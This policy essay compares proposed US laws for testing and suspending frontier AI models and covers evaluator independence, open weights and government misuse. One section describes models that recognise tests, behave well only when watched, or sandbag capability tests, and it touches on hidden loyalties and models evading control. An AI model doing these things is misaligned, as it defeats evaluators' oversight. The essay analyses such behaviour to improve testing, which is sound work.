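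The Future of Life Institute's AI Threat Prevention Act, published on 4 December, comes closest to a pre-release standard. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence.

| Proposal | Harms covered | Who tests | What it takes to stop a model | Who can stop it |
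|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes or loss of control | Private verifiers with a Commerce Department licence | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (a preliminary finding is enough for a short order) | The commerce secretary, subject to court review |
| Anthropic's draft | The same casualty figure or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk | A federal judge, at the department's request |
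| Senate draft | Not settled | Government auditors, alongside the developer's own proof | A judgement that the model is unsafe | The federal government, with a role for the courts |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, evading human control | Independent testers | Being among the most dangerous systems | Congress, through a ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, or that could disempower humanity | A new federal agency | Having the capability | Congress, through a ban that the agency enforces |

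The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of these known to name a threat to government. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, includes AI that could carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This wording presents a coup as one way for AI to take over, so it might not cover a general who uses an obedient model to seize power, because humans would still be in charge. Tegmark's own institute mentions cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in its summary of the AI Threat Prevention Act, but not the overthrow of a government.

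None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the act and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. The Sanders–Casar bills are also still in committee (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

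Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

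### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws, but also includes help with a "cyber weapon". It could therefore apply when human hackers use a model to black out a city, a case SB 53 leaves out.

The strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The verifier could examine the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months.

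This schedule isn't tied to releases. A developer must publish its own risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model, but it doesn't have to wait for the verifier. If it released a model every two months, three models could come out between the verifier's regular reports. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and if a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

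Verifiers would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and adds a 1% annual chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model would pass. At 6%, the expected loss would be $60 billion a year and the model would fail. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart with any confidence. The model would fail in both cases under a fixed limit of one in 10,000 a year, like the one Tegmark cites for reactors.

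Comparing total benefit with total risk also hides who bears the risk. Customers could get most of the benefit while the risk falls on people who have never used the model.

If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day.

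When the secretary could act depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if an attack is years away, so the secretary could act on a capability test alone. A court might instead give "imminent" its usual meaning and require evidence that an attack was near. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, seems to expect the narrower reading. It welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

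The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could win only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might take the job, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence, which is mild punishment for approving a model that someone later uses to help start a pandemic.

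### Anthropic's draft, step by step

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine the developer and its frontier models. The developer can pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
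2. An evaluator looks for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, from a cyberattack, or from a model evading its developer's controls.
3. An evaluator that finds such a risk must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
4. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model.
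5. The judge can order the suspension. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend the model.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) pointed out that the 72-hour deadline for telling the government runs from when the evaluator finishes the assessment, not from when the danger first appears. If an evaluator saw a model give alarming help with a virus on 5 March but didn't finish the assessment until 29 March, the deadline would be 1 April, 27 days after the discovery. A deadline that ran from the first credible evidence would fix this.

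Deciding what evidence should satisfy the judge would be harder. In the earlier example of two attempted biological attacks a year, a model that doubles the chance of success adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. Yet even with the model's help, there is a 96% chance that no attack succeeds in the coming year. A judge could accept both figures and still decide that the danger isn't imminent. For biological weapons, a standard should let the government act when a model has a demonstrated capability and weak safeguards, because the government may not learn of an attacker's plans in time.

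Some critics called the draft autocratic and accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK. This is partly a misunderstanding, because the threshold is for foreseen harm and the government can act before anyone dies. Three states already use the same figures. But the threshold does mean the government couldn't use this procedure to stop a model expected to help kill 40 people.

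The payment rule is a more serious weakness. An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope that the developer will hire it again. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposed a better approach, a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. This would prevent what The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls "evaluator shopping".

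When Anthropic published the framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic can reply that the framework is aimed at models with dangerous capabilities and at very large developers, including Anthropic. A small rival would have no new costs until it built a comparable model.

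Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before justifying the order, whereas Anthropic's draft would require a judge's agreement first. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay might be short. The greater obstacle would be persuading a judge when the evidence is technical and disputed.

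Anthropic says the draft reflects its June framework, but the reported power to suspend models covers fewer risks. Anthropic (2026) listed four categories of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Axios reports that the fourth is automated AI research, which isn't among the reported grounds for suspension.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and a slower pace at the frontier. A speed limit could apply before anyone had identified a specific attack or estimated its casualties, so it might catch dangers that the October draft would miss. Anthropic has already begun working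 with embedded evaluators.

The draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that federal law should leave states free to regulate child safety and other issues outside its scope. The FRONTIER Act also preserves state laws that protect minors. Both would therefore keep child safety and catastrophic risk under separate rules.

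The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and others in a letter asking senators for a stronger system. They wanted the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to keep the right to set stricter rules. They considered additional safety requirements for children's chatbots important but separate from this minimum.

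### Voluntary testing and a secret benchmark

Federal testing is voluntary until Congress acts. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the order directed several departments, including the Treasury and the Department of Defense through its National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover and how to assess them.

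There are good reasons to keep parts of this process secret. Realistic tests may use classified knowledge about weapons or about weaknesses in government networks. Published questions can also end up in training data, so a later model might score well because it was trained on the answers, and it might also learn to recognize a government test.

But if the threshold is secret too, a developer can't prepare for it, outside scientists can't say whether it makes sense, and nobody outside the government can check that officials treat companies equally. This became a practical concern within days, when the administration used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Without a published threshold, outsiders couldn't tell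 whether officials treated the two models differently because of the dangers they posed or because of the companies' relationships with the White House.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described the episode as a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it showed the need for federal legislation. The episode also shows why Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to limit which officials can stop a model. Besides the threshold, the agencies could publish which models they tested and whether each passed, without revealing any questions.

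Mandatory testing would also need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before release. CAISI couldn't block a model under this framework, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

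Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each evaluation takes one team 20 working days, the minimum the EU Code suggests for most systemic risks. The 30 evaluations would take 600 working days. One team working 250 days a year could complete only 12, so 18 models would be released without a completed evaluation. Three teams could handle all 30 if the releases didn't all come at once. The voluntary review also has little slack, because 30 calendar days contain only about 21 working days.

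The institute also questioned the framework's plan to create a new market of private assessors. It thought government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This is a reasonable objection to the FRONTIER Act too. Private verifiers may be able to pay specialists more, but a verifier with only one or two possible customers can hardly afford to lose one.

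### What a pass proves

A pass shows that particular testers did not get a dangerous result from one version of a model with the time and tools they had. It is more reassuring if the test catches most dangerous models. Suppose one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones pass, so about 2.3% of the models that pass are dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, the figure rises to 6.6%, so a pass is still evidence that a model is safe, but much weaker evidence.

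Tests can miss dangerous models because testers don't draw out everything a model can do. A terrorist group with six months may find better instructions, connect the model to other software or give it extra training. If testers measure a 12% success rate on a dangerous task and the threshold is 20%, the model passes. But if better methods double that rate, the model can reach 24% and should have failed. AISI recognised this problem when it called its cyber results a floor, and extra training produced large gains in the persuasion experiments. Testers can reduce the risk of passing a dangerous model by training it on the test task themselves and by setting the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin.

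The model may also change after the test. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", a significant change that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The act's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further) and releasing its weights.

A model that recognises a test is a different problem, because more of the same testing may not help. Suppose a model makes no unauthorised attack in 300 test runs. By the rule of three, its true rate is probably below 1%. But if it recognises 80% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 20% show how it would act outside a test. The limit becomes

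(3 ÷ 300) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5%.

Getting it back down to 1% would take 1,500 clean runs. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs is enough.

This calculation assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless situations as tests equally often. It may recognise the dangerous ones more often, since an invented chance to steal a password often looks staged. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises. Testers can ask it to sort test transcripts from real ones, but a model that was hiding its behaviour could also hide that ability.

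A model that recognises a capability test could also distort the result by deliberately giving wrong answers to appear less dangerous. Extra training that rewards correct answers on the task may expose this. For behaviour tests, evaluators can use tasks copied from real work, or watch how the model behaves when employees use it. Evaluators embedded in the company would be well placed to observe this ordinary use, and could also catch problems in models that the company never releases.

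### Why released weights make a mistake permanent

If evaluators wrongly pass a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off when someone finds the mistake. The June export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its models for nearly three weeks, which shows that a developer can do this even after a public release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies on their own computers, remove the safeguards and share them.

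Suppose a model that should have failed its tests is released and adds a 1% chance a year of a catastrophic attack. If the developer withdraws it after three months, the added risk is about 0.25%. If the weights are public and the yearly risk stays the same for ten years, the total is about 9.6%, nearly 40 times as high. The real difference could be smaller, because defences improve and attackers may move on to newer models. But a pass mark that is acceptable for a hosted model may be far too lenient for one with public weights.

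An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally also cover any model made by modifying the original's weights. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them get around it. These terms could stop a company from giving a banned model a little extra training and releasing it under a new name. But they wouldn't erase thousands of copies on other people's computers, some of them abroad.

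A standard could require developers to offer a model through their own service for several months before publishing its weights. During that time, real use might reveal dangers that the tests had missed, and the developer could still withdraw the model. Testers should also assume that attackers will remove every safeguard from a model with public weights, so they would have to judge the model by its capabilities alone.

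Open weights also help guard against threats to government, because they let outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission and make it harder for a few people to keep a powerful model to themselves. A government that could withdraw every capable model would have a great deal of power over its opponents. These are good reasons to keep publishing the weights of models that can't help cause a catastrophe, but they don't justify publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

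### When the government is the tester

The government is well suited to judge a model's biological weapons risk because it has the classified knowledge and its officials share the public's interest in preventing an attack. But when the tests cover threats to government stability, the people in charge of them may be those most able to misuse the model.

The government is also a major customer. Lau, Frame and Lennett reported that in June 2026 Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, replacing a Biden-era directive that centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards. If a president wanted military AI to obey him personally, the people testing it for hidden loyalties might be his own appointees.

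The FRONTIER Act does little about this. The president appoints the commerce secretary, who would appoint the under secretary and could overrule that official on emergency orders. The bill doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. That exclusion wouldn't cover an unlawful order, but officials would probably claim that their order was lawful. A developer could also delay publishing its report on a model deployed confidentially for national security reasons if it sent the report to the under secretary, so the public might know less about the models most useful in a coup than about other models.

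Officials can block a harmless model because its developer has annoyed them, or ignore a dangerous one because it serves them. Anthropic had reason to worry about the first, since the administration had banned the company from the Pentagon four months before forcing its models offline. That sequence doesn't prove retaliation, but a published threshold and a hearing before a judge would have made retaliation easier to rule out.

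A judge is much less help with the second mistake, because under Anthropic's draft the judge can refuse the Commerce Department's request but can't act if the department never makes one. The rule that no other agency may suspend a model would stop both hostile and honest officials at those agencies from intervening. A verifier that reported a model's loyalty to the president would depend on his administration for its licence.

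Parts of the FRONTIER Act could help correct this. State attorneys general could choose to receive verifiers' reports and referrals, so officials from both parties would probably see a warning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Congress could also ask the GAO to check that verifiers were independent of the White House, and to audit military models for hidden loyalties. The GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, so most presidents never choose one.

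The GAO couldn't suspend a model on its own. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive powers to the head of the GAO, because Congress can remove that person from office. The GAO could publish its findings, or give classified ones to the leaders of both parties, but a court would still have to order the suspension. Congress would therefore need to let someone other than the commerce secretary bring the case, such as a group of state attorneys general.

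The testing could be divided in the same way. Federal agencies would test for biological weapons and cyberattacks, while auditors who don't answer to the president would check for hidden loyalties and inspect who can use the most powerful models. The auditors could test refusals with matched requests from leaders of both parties, so that a model couldn't pass by protecting only the party in office. Developers would face two sets of testers, and auditors outside the executive branch would need security clearances that the executive branch normally grants. Congress would have to guarantee the auditors' access by law, or a president could block an audit by refusing to clear them.
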